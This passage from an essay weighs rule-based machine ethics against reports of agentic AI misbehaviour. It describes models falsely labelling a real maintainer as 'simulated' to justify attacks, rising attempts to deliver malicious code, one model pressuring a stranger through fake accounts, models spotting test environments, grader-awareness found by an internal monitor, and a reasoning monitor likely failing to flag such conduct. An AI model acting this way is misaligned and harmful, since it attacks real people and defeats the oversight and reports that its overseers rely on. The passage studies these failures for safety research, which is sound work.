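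But easy translation isn't always accurate. *Specula* reported in 2026 that AI-written formal models of software often omitted important behaviour. The AISI investigation provides evidence about one pair of labels, "real" and "simulated". All the models that Järviniemi and colleagues questioned gave some invalid reasons when asked whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 gave the most. Models also often described an internet service as real in one part of a run and simulated in another. A program that applied classical logic to these contradictory statements could derive any conclusion, including that an attack was permitted.

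Symbolic research has a tool for this in argumentation frameworks, which were designed to handle conflicting claims. A framework could represent the claim that the maintainer is simulated as an argument, and the evidence that he is real as an attack on it. This would make the weak inference from the instruction file easy to find, but someone would still have to recognise that it was weak.

It also matters which program supplies the labels. Random mistakes would make a system sometimes too cautious and sometimes too reckless, but the invalid arguments in the AISI study always favoured the attack. As the task went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated, though the available evidence didn't support this. It gave better answers to direct questions than its behaviour suggested. A designer could therefore have a separate program stop the agent before a risky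 action, put the question to another model that has no task to finish, and apply the rule to the answer. This should remove some of the bias, but the second model was also trained, and may have learned to give the answers that graders like.

### The size of the test problems

Zhong and colleagues found that nearly half the top-down systems in their overview, those that start from principles, had no evaluation. Some of their designers only talked through an example. Designers who ran tests usually made up their own scenarios, so nobody can compare the results. One team used ten situations in a simulated environment, and another used two puzzles, "Cake or Death" and the "Burning Room". MedEthEx's 18 possible cases and Dennis and colleagues' five-by-five grid were just as small. A shared simulator of an electricity network, in which learning agents have to balance comfort against fairness, appeared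 only in 2023.

Safety researchers also used small problems, so they can't object to them as such. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested learning agents on tiny grids for problems such as side effects, reward gaming and resistance to interruption. Each grid had a second score, hidden from the agent, which measured what the designers wanted. An agent that earned a high reward but a low hidden score had failed, and there is little reason to trust a method in a city if it fails on a tiny grid. Success on a tiny grid is much weaker evidence, because a larger world may contain difficulties that the grid leaves out. Alcaraz's ten-by-ten grid was likewise valuable because it exposed a failure, the taxi's trick of waiting for evening. Small problems were poor evidence when symbolic researchers used them to show that a design worked.

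Symbolic researchers studied scale as a computational problem. Shoham and Tennenholtz analysed how much harder it becomes to find a useful social law as the number of states grows, and others have measured the computing time that different ethical principles need. But a more capable agent, besides taking longer to check, also finds actions that its designers never considered. In the AISI study, attempts to deliver malicious code rose from 8 per cent with Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent with the more capable Mythos 5, and from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent over three successive OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues think the rise may be partly because practical obstacles had held the weaker models back. Tested on its own, the weakest model in each series would have looked fairly safe.

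Few researchers planned for such gains, even while they were happening. In March 2025 Zhong and colleagues said they focused on machines with explicit principles partly because machines could not yet think and behave like people to any substantial extent. They also recommended writing principles for one domain at a time, such as medicine, which suits a machine that works in one domain. Sixteen months later, Mythos 5 went from a hacking exercise to pressuring a stranger through fake accounts. Rules written for medicine, or for hacking exercises on closed networks, would have covered little of that behavior.

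As Walsh points out, existing systems already do harm. That is a good reason to work on a program like COMPAS, but researchers should still have asked which of their methods would stop working if machines became much more capable. They could have asked this, as Shulman and colleagues did in 2009, without predicting when it would happen.

Language models have also made it much easier to build large tests. An automated process wrote the 100 exercises in the AISI study, and Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations. But capable models can often detect a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. The programs on small grids couldn't detect a test, so their results didn't have this problem.

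### What an auditor can read

Symbolic researchers can also reply that people can audit written rules but not trained parameters. With GenEth, for example, an auditor can trace a decision to a particular clause. Some of these researchers' critics agreed. As Zhong and colleagues note, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that decision trees, which are chains of explicit tests, are far more transparent than complicated neural networks.

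The investigators of Mythos 5 had no such clause to find, only the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to verify either, because both come from the model under investigation. After a separate incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Slavkovik and colleagues want to treat violations differently according to the agent's reasons, but their scheme has the same problem, since Mythos 5 would have looked like an agent that had made an honest mistake.

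Trained parameters can be partly read, though. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that examines the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 rather than its words. It found signs that the model was taking account of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader and the model's behaviour changed, so the representation was helping to produce that behaviour. But researchers must decide what to look for before building such a monitor, whereas someone reading a list of rules may notice a problem that nobody was looking for.

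Readable rules help auditors, but they help less as trained components take over parts of the work. Alcaraz's taxi learned from readable arguments, but the numbers that then controlled its driving were unreadable. If a language model supplies the labels, an auditor can confirm that a rule was correctly applied to a false label, which is less than people usually want from an audit. Requiring an agent to record its labels and its reasons for them before it takes a risky action would still be useful. AISI detected the incident on 28 July and published its analysis on 23 October. Investigators would have known where to start if the agent had recorded that it labelled the maintainer "simulated" because his project contained instructions for an AI assistant.
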